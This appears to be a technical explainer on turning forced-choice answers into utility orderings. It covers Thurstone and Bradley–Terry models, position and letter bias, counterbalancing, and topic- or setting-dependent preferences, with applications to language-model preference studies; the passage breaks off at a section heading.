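# Option order, topic and the coherence of preferences elicited by forced choice

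## How forced choices are turned into a utility ordering

A forced choice question makes the respondent pick one of the options, with no "neither" or "equal" allowed. Psychologists were measuring preferences this way by the 1920s, food companies use the method in taste tests, and researchers now use it with language models. From many such answers, researchers try to rank everything on a list, and often to give each item a number for how much the respondent values it. An answer can depend partly on the order of the options or the subject under discussion, and this can affect the ranking.

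A researcher might ask whether a respondent would prefer that a stranger receive $1,000 or that a farm move 100 hens from cages into an open barn. The researcher asks twice, first with the money as option A and the hens as option B, then with the two swapped. Four patterns of answers are possible.

| Money is A, hens are B | Hens are A, money is B | What the respondent picked |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | the money, both times |
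| B | A | the hens, both times |
| A | A | whatever stood first |
| B | B | whatever stood second |

In the top two rows, the answer follows the content of the options, while in the bottom two it follows their position on the page. This second pattern, called position lock, is the extreme case of position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its position or letter label. Most position bias is milder, and a respondent who has it can also have a real preference.

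Two answers are too few to distinguish a consistent pattern from chance variation, so researchers repeat the question. Suppose the respondent sees each order ten times and picks the hens nine times when they are listed first, but only six times when they are listed second. Listing the hens first evidently makes the respondent more likely to pick them. Counterbalancing means showing each pair equally often in both orders and averaging the choices, which here gives the hens 15 wins out of 20, or 75%. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, described this as an effort to "balance out" the effects of order, but cautioned that neither of the two models of order effects he reviewed implies that the balancing is exactly right.

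Swapping the options leaves the letter A attached to first place, so it cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, address this by giving the options random identifiers. They also present the options in both orders and use four wordings of each question.

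### From majorities to a ranking

If the respondent chooses the hens over the money 75% of the time, it is natural to infer that they prefer the hens. Repeating this for every pair on the list gives a set of preferences, which form a ranking if and only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the respondent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a respondent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and the same holds for indifference.

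On a finite list, these conditions are enough to give every option a number, such as the count of other options it beats. These numbers form a utility function U, with U(x) greater than U(y) exactly when the respondent prefers x to y. A respondent who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x cannot have such a function, because U(x) would have to be greater than itself. A respondent has a single utility ordering when one ranking of all the options holds in every setting and a utility function represents it.

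A forced-choice survey can reveal failures of transitivity, since the answers may contain cycles, but it can hardly reveal failures of completeness, because the format demands an answer to every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes several ways in which a person may lack a preference. She may not have thought about the matter, though reflection would settle it. Reflection may be able to settle it in more than one way. Or the options may differ in advantages that she cannot compare on a common scale, as when someone has to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. In each case she will still give an answer if forced to choose, so a full table of answers is not evidence of a full set of preferences.

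This procedure produces ordinal scores, which show only the order of the options. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 900, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, so it can show that the hens beat the money by twice as much as the money beats a third option. Majorities alone cannot establish the sizes of these gaps.

### From frequencies to distances

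Counting majorities treats 15 wins out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20. Random utility models use the difference. They assign each option a fixed average utility and add noise at each choice, so a respondent is more likely to choose the option with the lower average when the two averages are close. How often respondents choose one option over another therefore indicates how far apart the average utilities are.

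The older of the two standard models dates from 1927. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions does not always give the same verdict. He supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. In modern notation, each time the question comes up option x draws a utility from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), option y does likewise, and the respondent picks the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Option x wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

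P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Thurstone's simplest version, which he called Case V, gives every option the same standard deviation and takes that as the unit of measurement. The gap between two options is then 1.414 × z, where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion. The origin of the scale is arbitrary, so one option can sit at zero.

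The other model takes its name from Bradley and his co-author Terry, who published it in 1952, although Bradley credits Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, for chess, in 1929. Each option has a positive worth π, and wins in proportion to it:

P(x over y) = π(x) / [π(x) + π(y)]

The utility, u, is the natural logarithm of the worth. In terms of u, the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)]), so the utility gap u(x) − u(y) equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y. Those odds are x's wins over y divided by its losses.

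A table of invented data shows how to turn choices into a utility ordering by hand. It adds a third option, in which a city plants ten street trees, and assumes the respondent faces each pair 20 times, ten times with each option first.

| Pair | Wins and losses | Share won | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone Case V gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens over money | 15–5 | 0.75 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Money over trees | 15–5 | 0.75 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.95 |
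| Hens over trees | 18–2 | 0.90 | ln 9 = 2.20 | 1.81 |

If the trees are set at zero, the Bradley–Terry model puts the money at 1.10 and the hens at 2.20. That calculation did not use the last row, which compares hens with trees directly, so the row can serve as a check. It also gives a gap of 2.20, equal to the sum of the two smaller gaps. On Thurstone's model the smaller gaps add up to 1.91, while the direct comparison gives 1.81. This difference is small in terms of choices, since a gap of 1.91 predicts that the hens will beat the trees 91% of the time, and they did so 90% of the time. Bradley likewise found that the two models give very similar results in applications.

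Real tables do not add up so neatly, so the analyst looks for the worths that best fit all the frequencies together. Bradley's procedure starts by giving every option the same worth. It then calculates each option's new worth by dividing its total wins by a sum with one term for each rival. Each term is the number of times the two options were paired, divided by their combined worth from the previous round. The new worths are rescaled to add up to one, and the cycle repeats. In the table above, the hens have 33 wins, the money 20 and the trees 7. The first round gives worths of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, which are the options' shares of all wins. The second gives 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09, because the calculation begins to reflect which rivals each option beat. The worths settle at 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, a ratio of 9 to 3 to 1, and the logarithms of those ratios are the gaps already found by hand.

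A best fit always exists, more or less, so its existence proves little. Bradley tests the fit against a looser model that gives each pair its own probability and so matches any table perfectly. If the looser model does much better, one scale does not describe the choices. (Conditions known as stochastic transitivity check the frequencies for coherence without assuming either formula.)

The routine is the same for long lists, but a computer does the work. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of a language model, the researchers wrote 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times. They computed each option's share of the choices in a pair over all repetitions and both orders, then fitted Thurstone's means and standard deviations to those shares. They measured coherence by how often the option that the fit favoured was also the one the model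 had chosen more often. This measure depends only on which option in each pair is favoured, so a fit can score perfectly even if every gap on the scale is the wrong size.

### What an exchange rate assumes

The sizes of the gaps depend on assumptions about noise that are not needed to find the order. Thurstone illustrates this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. In his example, judgments of specimen A vary with a standard deviation of 1, those of B with 1.5 and those of C with 2.25. B lies one unit above A, and C lies one and a half units above B. Observers will prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B 71% of the time. Case V would therefore give two equal gaps, though the second is actually 50% larger, but it would still put the three specimens in the right order.

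An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same fitted utility as a given quantity of another, such as the number of trees that a respondent values as much as $1,000. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) derived exchange rates from utilities fitted to language models. It fitted a curve for each good, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and then calculated which quantities of two goods have equal utility.

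For the invented respondent, ten trees have a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1.10. If a further option, 1,000 trees, has a utility of 2.20, the money lies halfway between the two quantities of trees. Halfway on a logarithmic curve from 10 to 1,000 is 100, so $1,000 is worth 100 trees. If the money's utility were 1.65 instead, the ranking would stay the same, but the money would lie three quarters of the way up and the exchange rate would rise to about 316 trees. The ranking alone shows only that $1,000 is worth somewhere between 10 and 1,000 trees.

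This makes a fitted exchange rate a cardinal claim, which requires much more than a coherent ordering. A researcher could avoid the problem by adding trees until the respondent was indifferent between them and the money. That indifference is a fact about the ordering, so stretching the utility scale does not change it, although it can change a rate read off a fitted curve.

### What "topic dependence" can mean

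So far we have assumed that the respondent has one set of preferences and answers in one setting. People who say that preferences "depend on the topic" may disagree with this in several ways, partly because "topic" has two meanings. It can mean the option topic, which is the subject of the options, such as money or animal welfare. It can also mean the setting, which is the task, conversation or earlier questions that surround a choice.

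One possibility is that position bias varies with the topic of the options while the underlying preferences stay the same. For example, a respondent might pick the first option 50% of the time when both options are sums of money, and 80% of the time when both concern farm animals. This topic-dependent position bias can also vary with the setting. Bradley's framework allows for it. One of his models multiplies the worth of whichever option comes first by an order effect, and he points to a test of whether one order effect is enough for all pairs or different pairs need different ones.

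The choice itself can also change with the setting. Suppose the respondent picks the hens over the money 75% of the time in a plain survey, but 30% of the time after a conversation about household debt. The options are worded identically, and both orders are shown equally often in each case. If position bias cannot account for the shift, this is a topic-dependent preference, where "topic" means the setting. Bradley also gives a test for such differences, which he proposes for answers from different groups of people or different conditions of evaluation. The test fits one set of worths to each condition and another to all the answers together, then measures how much worse the common set fits.

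Even when the setting never changes and the ordering within each option topic is flawless, the orderings may not fit together. For example, a respondent might prefer $1,000 to $500 and rescuing 100 hens to rescuing ten, but also prefer $500 to rescuing 100 hens and rescuing ten hens to $1,000. Then $1,000 beats $500, which beats 100 hens, which beat ten hens, which beat $1,000, so the two lists cannot be merged into one. A survey that compared money only with money and hens only with hens would miss this. Bradley requires the comparisons to be connected for a related reason. If no question links two groups of items, the answers don't determine where one group's scale stands relative to the other's. He also reports, from long experience with food and consumer tests, that when his model fits badly, the cause is often an item with some characteristic that the others lack, which may sway the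 judgment whenever that item appears. Options from different topics are likely to differ in this way.

Testing these possibilities requires different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can show what averaging over the two option orders removes and which sets of choices no single preference ordering could have produced, but finding out how often either problem arises takes experiments. Experiments on people can measure how much the order of options and the order of questions change their answers, and whether choices that are coherent within a topic stay coherent across topics. With language models, experimenters first have to find out whether an answer that flips with the order of the options reflects a weak preference or none at all. They can then give a model the same options in different settings and test whether one utility function predicts its choices in all of them.

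## What reversing the options cancels and what it leaves in

Counterbalancing removes position bias if the bias affects every option in the same way. The average over both orders then identifies the preferred option, although it usually understates how strongly the respondent prefers it. If some options gain more from a good position than others do, the average can name the wrong winner. (Derivations without a named source are original here, and their figures are invented.)

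### When the bias cancels

Write d for the utility gap between the hens and the money, so that d is positive if the respondent prefers the hens. In the Bradley–Terry model, d equals the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing the hens. Now suppose that coming first adds b to an option's log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the hens become

- d + b when the hens come first
- d − b when the money comes first.

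The average of the two is d, and half the difference between them is b, so two orders are enough to find both the preference and the bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to remove position effects from the verdicts of language models that judge pairs of answers, and proves when the solution is unique. The comparisons must connect all the options, and the orders must vary enough to separate the bias from the utilities. If all pairs share one bias, showing a single pair in both orders meets the second condition. A survey that compares only money with hens and always lists money first doesn't meet it, because a preference for money and a bias towards the first option would produce the same answers.

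Most surveys average the shares of choices instead of the log-odds. Write σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The counterbalanced share for the hens is then

½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

This share is above one half exactly when d is positive. The proof does not need the logistic formula, only that a larger lead gives a larger chance of winning. Let F(d) be the chance that an option wins when it comes first and leads by d. When the hens come first, they win F(d) of the time. When the money comes first, it wins F(−d) of the time, so the hens win 1 − F(−d) of the time. The average of these two figures is above one half exactly when F(d) is greater than F(−d), which is when d is positive.

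The proof works only if F is the same for the hens and the money, meaning that an option's topic doesn't affect how much it gains from coming first.

### Why the gaps shrink

Suppose the respondent prefers the hens by d = 1 and has a bias of b = 3. The hens win 98.2% of the time when they come first and 11.9% when they come second, an average of 55.1%. An analyst who converts this average back into a utility gap gets 0.20, a fifth of the true gap. The table shows how the same gap appears at other levels of bias.

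| Bias b | Hens win when first | Hens win when second | Average share | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 0.08 |

The general formula for the apparent gap is

d + ln[ (c + e^d) / (1 + c·e^d) ], where c = (e^b + e^−b) / 2

When the true gap d is small, the apparent gap is about 2d/(1 + c), or 0.18d when b = 3. Larger gaps shrink proportionally less. With the same b, a true gap of 4 appears as 1.86.

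Bias that varies with the option topic therefore makes equal preferences look unequal. A respondent might have no position bias when choosing between sums of money, but a bias of 3 when choosing between numbers of hens, and prefer $1,000 to $500 as strongly as 100 hens to ten. If both preference gaps are 1, a perfectly counterbalanced survey will show the respondent choosing the preferred option 73% of the time for money and 55% for hens. The respondent would seem to care five times as much about the difference in money as about the difference in hens.

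It can also change the ranking. Suppose the true utilities are 2 for the hens, 1 for $1,000 and 0 for $500, with a bias of 4 whenever the hens are in the pair and none when both options are money. The hens beat $1,000 52% of the time and $500 56% of the time, but $1,000 beats $500 73% of the time. On average across their two pairs, $1,000 wins 61% of the time and the hens win 54%. When a survey includes every pair equally often, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, so it wrongly puts $1,000 first even though the majority in every pair favors the option with the higher true utility.

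Even a bias that is the same for all pairs distorts the gaps estimated from order-averaged choices. In the previous section's example, two gaps of 1.10 added up to the third, 2.20. With a bias of 2 throughout, the averages would give gaps of 0.50, 0.50 and 1.19. The first two no longer add up to the third, although the respondent has a single set of utilities and follows the model exactly within each order. Cai and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to order-averaged data is misspecified whenever there is a position effect. A test of fit on such data could reject a single scale because of the averaging alone.

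### Models with an order term

The alternative is to keep the two orders apart and estimate the bias along with the utilities. As Bradley recounts, Scheffé allowed for order effects in 1952 with an analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in results among its possible sources. Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model followed in the 1970s. Beaver and Gokhale's version of 1975 adds an amount δ to the worth of the option that comes first and subtracts it from the other:

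P(x over y) = [π(x) + δ] / [π(x) + π(y)] when x comes first

P(x over y) = [π(x) − δ] / [π(x) + π(y)] when y comes first

Davidson and Beaver's model of 1977 multiplies instead. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe it in terms of sports teams, where coming first corresponds to playing at home:

P(x over y) = γπ(x) / [γπ(x) + π(y)] when x comes first

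The logarithm of γ is the bias b, so this is the model used above. A computer fits it by adjusting the worths until each option's expected wins match its actual wins, and adjusting γ until the expected total of wins for first-placed options matches the actual total. Bradley prefers the multiplicative version. In the additive one, δ has to be smaller than both worths, or some probabilities would be negative, and he calls this restriction awkward.

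The choice between the two models affects what counterbalancing achieves. Under the additive model, δ cancels out of the average share, which equals exactly π(x) / [π(x) + π(y)], so it is slightly puzzling that Bradley says neither model shows balancing to be exactly right. He may have been thinking of the spread of the answers. The total from ten choices at a 70% chance and ten at a 50% chance varies a little less than the total from 20 choices at 60%, so the usual margin of error is too wide.

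A third possibility is that the respondent sometimes chooses by position alone, taking the first option on a fraction q of occasions and choosing on content otherwise. Neither averaging the shares nor averaging the log-odds then recovers the true gap. The hens were chosen 98.2% of the time when listed first and 11.9% when listed second, and these two figures have very different interpretations under the three accounts.

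| How position acts | Implied utility gap | Hens' share without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to one share and subtracts from the other | 0.20 | 55% |
| Shifts the log-odds | 1.00 | 73% |
| Replaces the comparison on some occasions | 1.89 | 87% |

Under all three, the respondent prefers the hens, but the strength of that preference differs by a factor of nine. No amount of data on this one pair can show which is right, though data on many pairs might. If position sometimes replaces the comparison, the hens' share should fall by the same number of percentage points, q, whatever they are paired with. If position shifts the log-odds, the fall should be largest for close pairs and small for lopsided ones.

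Recent work on language models favours the log-odds version. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient for position rather than average win rates. Standard software can fit such a model, including the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), and the researcher can give each topic its own bias. The model is an improvement if the bias acts on the log-odds, but any gap or exchange rate estimated from it also depends on that assumption.

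### When the bias belongs to the option

So far b has been the same whichever option came first, but it could differ between options. For example, a vivid description might gain a lot from being read first, while a dull one gained nothing.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing option A over option B are 0.5 when A comes first and −1.5 when A comes second. In one account, A has a utility of 0.5 and B has a utility of 1, and B gains 1 in first place and loses 1 in second. The log-odds are then 0.5 − (1 − 1) = 0.5 with A first and 0.5 − (1 + 1) = −1.5 with B first. In a second account, A still has a utility of 0.5, but B has a utility of 0 and gains 2 in first place and nothing in second. The log-odds are again 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 with A first and 0.5 − (0 + 2) = −1.5 with B first. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, but the respondent prefers B under the first and A under the second, and no number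 of repetitions of the same questions would show which is correct.

Butler and Whelan's most general model gives each option two strengths, one for when it appears first ("home") and one for when it appears second ("away"), and the data determine all of these strengths up to a common constant. The data therefore show that B is stronger in one position than in the other, but not which point between its two strengths is its utility. Averaging log-odds over the two orders picks the midpoint by convention.

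If all options are equally sensitive to order, the convention moves every utility by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. More generally, each option can have one bonus for being listed first and another for being listed second. The average log-odds of x over y across the two orders then equal the utility gap plus x's average bonus minus y's, where an option's average bonus is the mean of its two bonuses. Reversing the options therefore removes position bias if x and y have the same average bonus; otherwise the difference between their average bonuses remains.

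This is why comparisons within a topic can be accurate when comparisons across topics are not. Suppose every option about hens gains 2 from being listed first and nothing from being listed second, while sums of money gain nothing in either position. When 100 hens are compared with ten hens, each option gets the bonus in one of the two orders, so it cancels. When hens are compared with money, only the hens get the bonus, so averaging the two orders leaves them 1 too high against every sum of money. Hens and money are each ranked correctly among themselves, but the two rankings are combined incorrectly. This can badly distort exchange rates. In the earlier example, $1,000 was worth 100 trees, on a curve that ran from 0 for ten trees to 2.20 for 1,000. Raising all the tree options by 1 would cut that to about 12 trees.

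Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for a bias towards elaborate answers. If an analyst raises the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowers the estimated bias by the same amount, the predicted choices do not change. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the model fitted the data equally well whatever value they gave the bias, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. They could estimate a position effect common to all items, because the order varied. To separate bias from quality, they show the same content at two levels of elaboration, so that elaboration changes while quality stays fixed. An average bonus for a topic raises the same problem as elaboration, because it stays with the option in both positions. But topic is harder to vary, because a researcher cannot easily change the topic of an option such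 as 100 hens while keeping its content the same.

If coming first hurts neither option, an option x that wins the majority of choices even when it comes second must have a higher utility than its rival y. In that case x's weaker strength, from second place, is greater than y's stronger one, from first place, so x has the higher utility wherever between those strengths the utilities lie. Only pairs whose majority choice changes with the order, like A and B above, remain ambiguous. For a cross-topic comparison, winning in both orders is therefore much better evidence than winning on average across them.

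### Position lock, indifference and chance

A respondent who always takes the first option chooses the hens every time they come first and never when they come second, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that this makes low scores ambiguous on a common measure of how firmly a language model holds its values. The measure takes the distance of each question's counterbalanced share from one half, doubles it, and averages over all the questions. A score of 1 means the model always chose the same option on each question, whatever the order, and 0 means its choices split evenly on every question. A score near 0 can therefore come from balanced preferences or from position lock, where the model always chooses the option in the same position, as some models do.

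The raw answers in each order tell more than the average.

| Respondent | Hens chosen when first | Hens chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Is indifferent, and settles ties by taking the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers the hens by 2, with a bias of 7 | over 99% | 1% | 50% |

Schaafsma (1973), in *Paired Comparisons with Order-Effects*, argues for keeping these answers separate. In his example, each taster drinks two brands of brandy in an order set by a coin toss and has to name the better cup. The two orders and two choices give four possible outcomes per taster, and he shows that recording only the preferred brand discards relevant information.

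Separate records for each order distinguish the random chooser from the other three respondents, but they can't show whether someone ignores the options or weighs them, finds them equal and then chooses by habit. They also can't rule out a real preference. The respondent in the last row would choose the hens 88% of the time if there were no position bias, yet with ten questions in each order there is a 93% chance that every answer will be the first option. Fitting a model with an order term doesn't solve this problem, because any finite preference is compatible with choosing the same position every time if the bias is large enough.

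The researcher can also improve one option, say by raising the money from $1,000 to $1,100, and ask again in both orders. A respondent who was only breaking a tie should now take the money in either position. One who still chooses whichever option comes first either isn't comparing the two or has a bias larger than the improvement. Larger improvements can help distinguish these explanations.

Won and colleagues propose checking for lock by seeing whether the same letter wins the majority of answers after the options swap labels. The results need to be compared with chance, because a random chooser will sometimes pass. With 20 answers in each order, a random chooser has a 0.412 chance of giving A the majority, the same chance for B, and a 0.176 chance of a tie. The same letter therefore wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so about six of their 18 questions would look locked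 even if every answer were random. It would be better to require the same letter to win at least 15 of the 20 answers in each order, which would happen by chance on fewer than one question in a thousand.

The check finds questions on which position outweighs content, but content will still affect the answers to some of them. Under the log-odds model, with letters tied to places, the majority letter stays the same whenever the bias b is larger in size than the preference d. The respondent with d = 1 and b = 3 therefore counts as locked, even though the change in the hens' share from 98% to 12% reveals a preference for them.

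### Letter and place

Since an ordinary swap leaves the letter A attached to first place, separating a liking for the letter from a liking for the place takes four arrangements. Let p be the bias towards first place and l the bias towards the letter A. The log-odds of choosing the hens are:

| | Hens labelled A | Hens labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Hens come first | d + p + l | d + p − l |
| Hens come second | d − p + l | d − p − l |

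An ordinary swap uses only the top left and bottom right cells. If the two biases simply add, the average of these cells is d, so the swap is enough for a researcher who only wants to measure the preference. The difference between the cells gives p + l, but not p or l separately.

The sum can mislead because p and l may have opposite signs. If p is 1.5 and l is −1.5, the two biases cancel within each question and the respondent appears to have none. If the letters are removed, the respondent shows a bias of 1.5 towards the option listed first. In the two unused cells, the biases reinforce each other and the log-odds are d + 3 and d − 3. A bias measured in one format therefore may not carry over to another.

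Experiments on language models suggest that the distinction matters, though they disagree on the direction. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer of each exam question through positions A to D and found that some models tended to avoid D, but acknowledges that its method cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues that separated the two. Shuffling the letters among the positions hardly changed how unevenly the models spread their answers, while removing the letters reduced the unevenness on one index from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. This result points to letters as the main cause, though the models are old.

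*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports an effect in the opposite direction. Models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. This does not contradict Zheng's result, because writing a question is a different task from choosing an option, but it shows that letters can weaken a preference for first place as well as create a bias of their own.

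When a question has more than two options, researchers usually rotate them. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asks a question with K possible answers K times, moving each answer one position along every time, so that each occupies every position once. Four options need four versions instead of the 24 that would cover every order. Because the letters stay with the positions, rotation, like the two-option swap, can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. Chawla and colleagues separate the two by using random identifiers.

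### Crossing order with setting

The order checks above each apply within one setting, so a preference can pass all of them in each of two settings and still reverse between the two. The respondent from the previous section chose the hens 75% of the time in a plain survey and 30% after a conversation about household debt. Suppose there were 20 answers in each combination of setting and order.

| Setting | Hens chosen when first | Hens chosen when second | Average | Utility gap d | Bias b |
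|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain survey | 17 of 20 (85%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 75% | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| After a conversation about debt | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 30% | −0.90 | 0.49 |

The hens win in both orders in the plain survey, but the money wins in both orders after the conversation. A researcher who used only one setting would report a clear preference with a mild position bias. A researcher who pooled the two settings would find the hens chosen 52.5% of the time and might report indifference. Averaging over settings can therefore hide a reversal, much as averaging over orders hides a lock.

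To detect this, the design has to cross order with setting, so that each pair appears in identical words in both orders in every setting. Each cell should have the same number of answers, and each answer should come from a fresh conversation or a different person, since an earlier question can influence a later one. If the options have letters, the letters need to vary too, which makes eight cells per pair. It also helps to include a conversation of similar length on an unrelated subject. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell whether debt changed the answer or any conversation would have.

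The analysis is a logistic regression. Code O as +1 when the hens come first and −1 when the money does, and S as +½ for the plain survey and −½ for the conversation. Then

log-odds of choosing the hens = d + b·O + s·S + t·O·S

Here d and b are averages over the two settings, s is the change in preference between settings, and t is the change in position bias. In the example, s is 2.07 with a standard error of 0.53, almost four standard errors from zero, while t is 0.07 with the same standard error. The 80 answers therefore show a change in preference but no detectable change in position bias. To call the change a reversal, the gaps in the two settings must also lie on opposite sides of zero by more than chance would explain. They do, by 3.0 and 2.5 standard errors.

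Whether s counts as an "interaction" depends on how the researcher codes the answer. If the outcome is "chose the hens", s is a main effect of setting and t is the interaction of setting with order. If the outcome is "chose the first option", s becomes the interaction and t the main effect. This is because a preference for the hens now appears as an effect of order, with the first option chosen more often when it is the hens, so a change in that preference between settings appears as an interaction between setting and order. Two studies can therefore report results that sound opposite only because they coded the answer differently.

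With more than two options, Bradley's test for different groups or conditions can be used to check whether the settings have different sets of worths. For t options and g settings, it compares the loss of fit from using one common set against a chi-square distribution with (g − 1)(t − 1) degrees of freedom. In his example, two judges taste roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each judge compares every pair five times. The diets got 1, 7 and 7 wins from one judge and 7, 5 and 3 from the other. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 look like indifference, and the test for a preference in the pooled data gives a chi-square of only 1.07. The test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, well above the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same method tests for topic-dependent preferences when two settings replace the two judges and each fit includes an order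 term.

A setting could still shift the estimated gap by changing the options' average bonuses instead of their utilities. After talking about debt, for example, a respondent might pay special attention to money when it comes first, which would shift the gap by half of whatever the money gained there. This explanation is most plausible when the winner changes with the order in at least one setting. In the table above, the hens win in the plain survey and the money wins after the conversation, each even when listed second. As long as being listed first hurts neither option, a single preference can't produce both results, however the order effects are divided between positions.

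## When topic dependence rules out a single ordering

A change of setting can alter a respondent's answers in several ways, only some of which are incompatible with a single utility ordering. The conversation about household debt might have made the answers noisier, changed how the respondent interpreted the options, or swayed the choice without changing anything relevant to it.

| What differs between settings | What remains |
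|---|---|
| Only the noise | The whole ranking, although exchange rates may be wrong |
| The ranking, because the setting changes what the options amount to | A ranking of options as they stand in each setting |
| The ranking, although nothing relevant has changed | A partial ranking, of the pairs whose order never reverses |

### Changes in noise

Suppose the conversation halves the log-odds of every choice, so that an option that used to win 75% of the time now wins 63%. The same option still wins the majority of the time in each pair, so the ranking doesn't change. Exchange rates don't change either. In the earlier example, $1,000 was halfway between ten trees and 1,000 trees, and it stays halfway when both gaps halve.

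Noise that affects only some options is more harmful. Suppose the respondent finds 1,000 trees hard to picture, which halves the log-odds of choosing them over the money to 0.55 but leaves the log-odds of choosing the money over ten trees at 1.10. An analyst who assumes equal noise and adds the two gaps will now place the money two thirds of the way up, and the exchange rate will rise from 100 trees to about 215, although the respondent's preferences have not changed.

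Choice frequencies depend only on the size of the gap in value between two options relative to the noise, so they can't show whether a respondent has become less certain or cares less about everything. Either way, a shift in frequencies is compatible with a single ranking if the majority choice in every pair stays the same.

### Changes in what the options amount to

A diner who orders red wine with beef and white wine with fish has no single ranking of wines, but may have a coherent ranking of meals. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The best choice depends on the woman, since the same man matched with a different woman is a different outcome. They set such cases aside to study frames, which they define as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the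 order of names on a ballot.

The conversation about debt could fall on either side of this line. If it leads the respondent to imagine a stranger who is behind on the rent, the $1,000 is worth more than it was before. A utility function U(x, s), defined over both options and settings, can then rank the hens above the money in the plain survey and below it after the conversation.

But such a function exists whenever the choices within each setting are transitive. The respondent is never asked to compare the hens in the plain survey with the money after the conversation, so the analyst can rank every outcome in one setting above every outcome in the other. The function's existence is therefore no evidence that the outcomes really differ between settings.

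A better test is to write the supposed difference into the options. In one neutral setting, the researcher can ask the respondent to choose between the hens and $1,000 for a stranger in debt, and then between the hens and $1,000 for a stranger with no debts. If the respondent chooses the money in the first case and the hens in the second, what the respondent assumed about the stranger could explain the reversal. If the respondent chooses the hens both times, something else must explain the reversal.

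### Separability

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) calls one attribute preferentially independent of another if the ranking of the first attribute's levels does not depend on the level of the second. The diner's ranking of wines depends on the food, so wine is not preferentially independent of food. If we treat the setting as an attribute, a respondent has a single utility ordering exactly when the options are preferentially independent of the setting.

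Additive separability, U(x, s) = u(x) + w(s), is a stronger condition. It makes the gap between two options the same in every setting. If the noise is also constant, the respondent will choose the hens equally often in every setting. Someone who chooses them 90% of the time in one setting and 55% in another ranks the options the same way in both, but either the gap or the noise has changed.

The two conditions also come apart within a single setting, when one option can contain goods from two topics. Suppose a respondent prefers

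- ten hens alone to $500 alone
- $500 with 100 hens to $1,000 with ten hens
- $1,000 alone to 100 hens alone.

The respondent may always want more money and more hens, so that each good is preferentially independent of the other. These choices contain no cycle, so some utility function represents them, but it can't have the form u(money) + v(hens) with u(0) = v(0) = 0. If it did, the first choice would mean that v(10) > u(500), and the second that u(500) + v(100) > u(1000) + v(10). Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives v(100) > u(1000), which contradicts the third choice. This respondent has a single ordering but no fixed rate of exchange between hens and dollars, because the value of extra hens depends on how much money comes with them.

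Debreu (1960), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that continuous preferences have an additive utility if at least three goods matter and every group of goods is preferentially independent of the rest. With two goods, a further condition has to exclude patterns like the one above. The resulting utilities are unique apart from their unit and zero points, so the sizes of the gaps between them have meaning without any assumption about noise. A survey whose options each contain a single good can't establish that such utilities exist, because its options include no combinations of goods.

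### Choosing from a list

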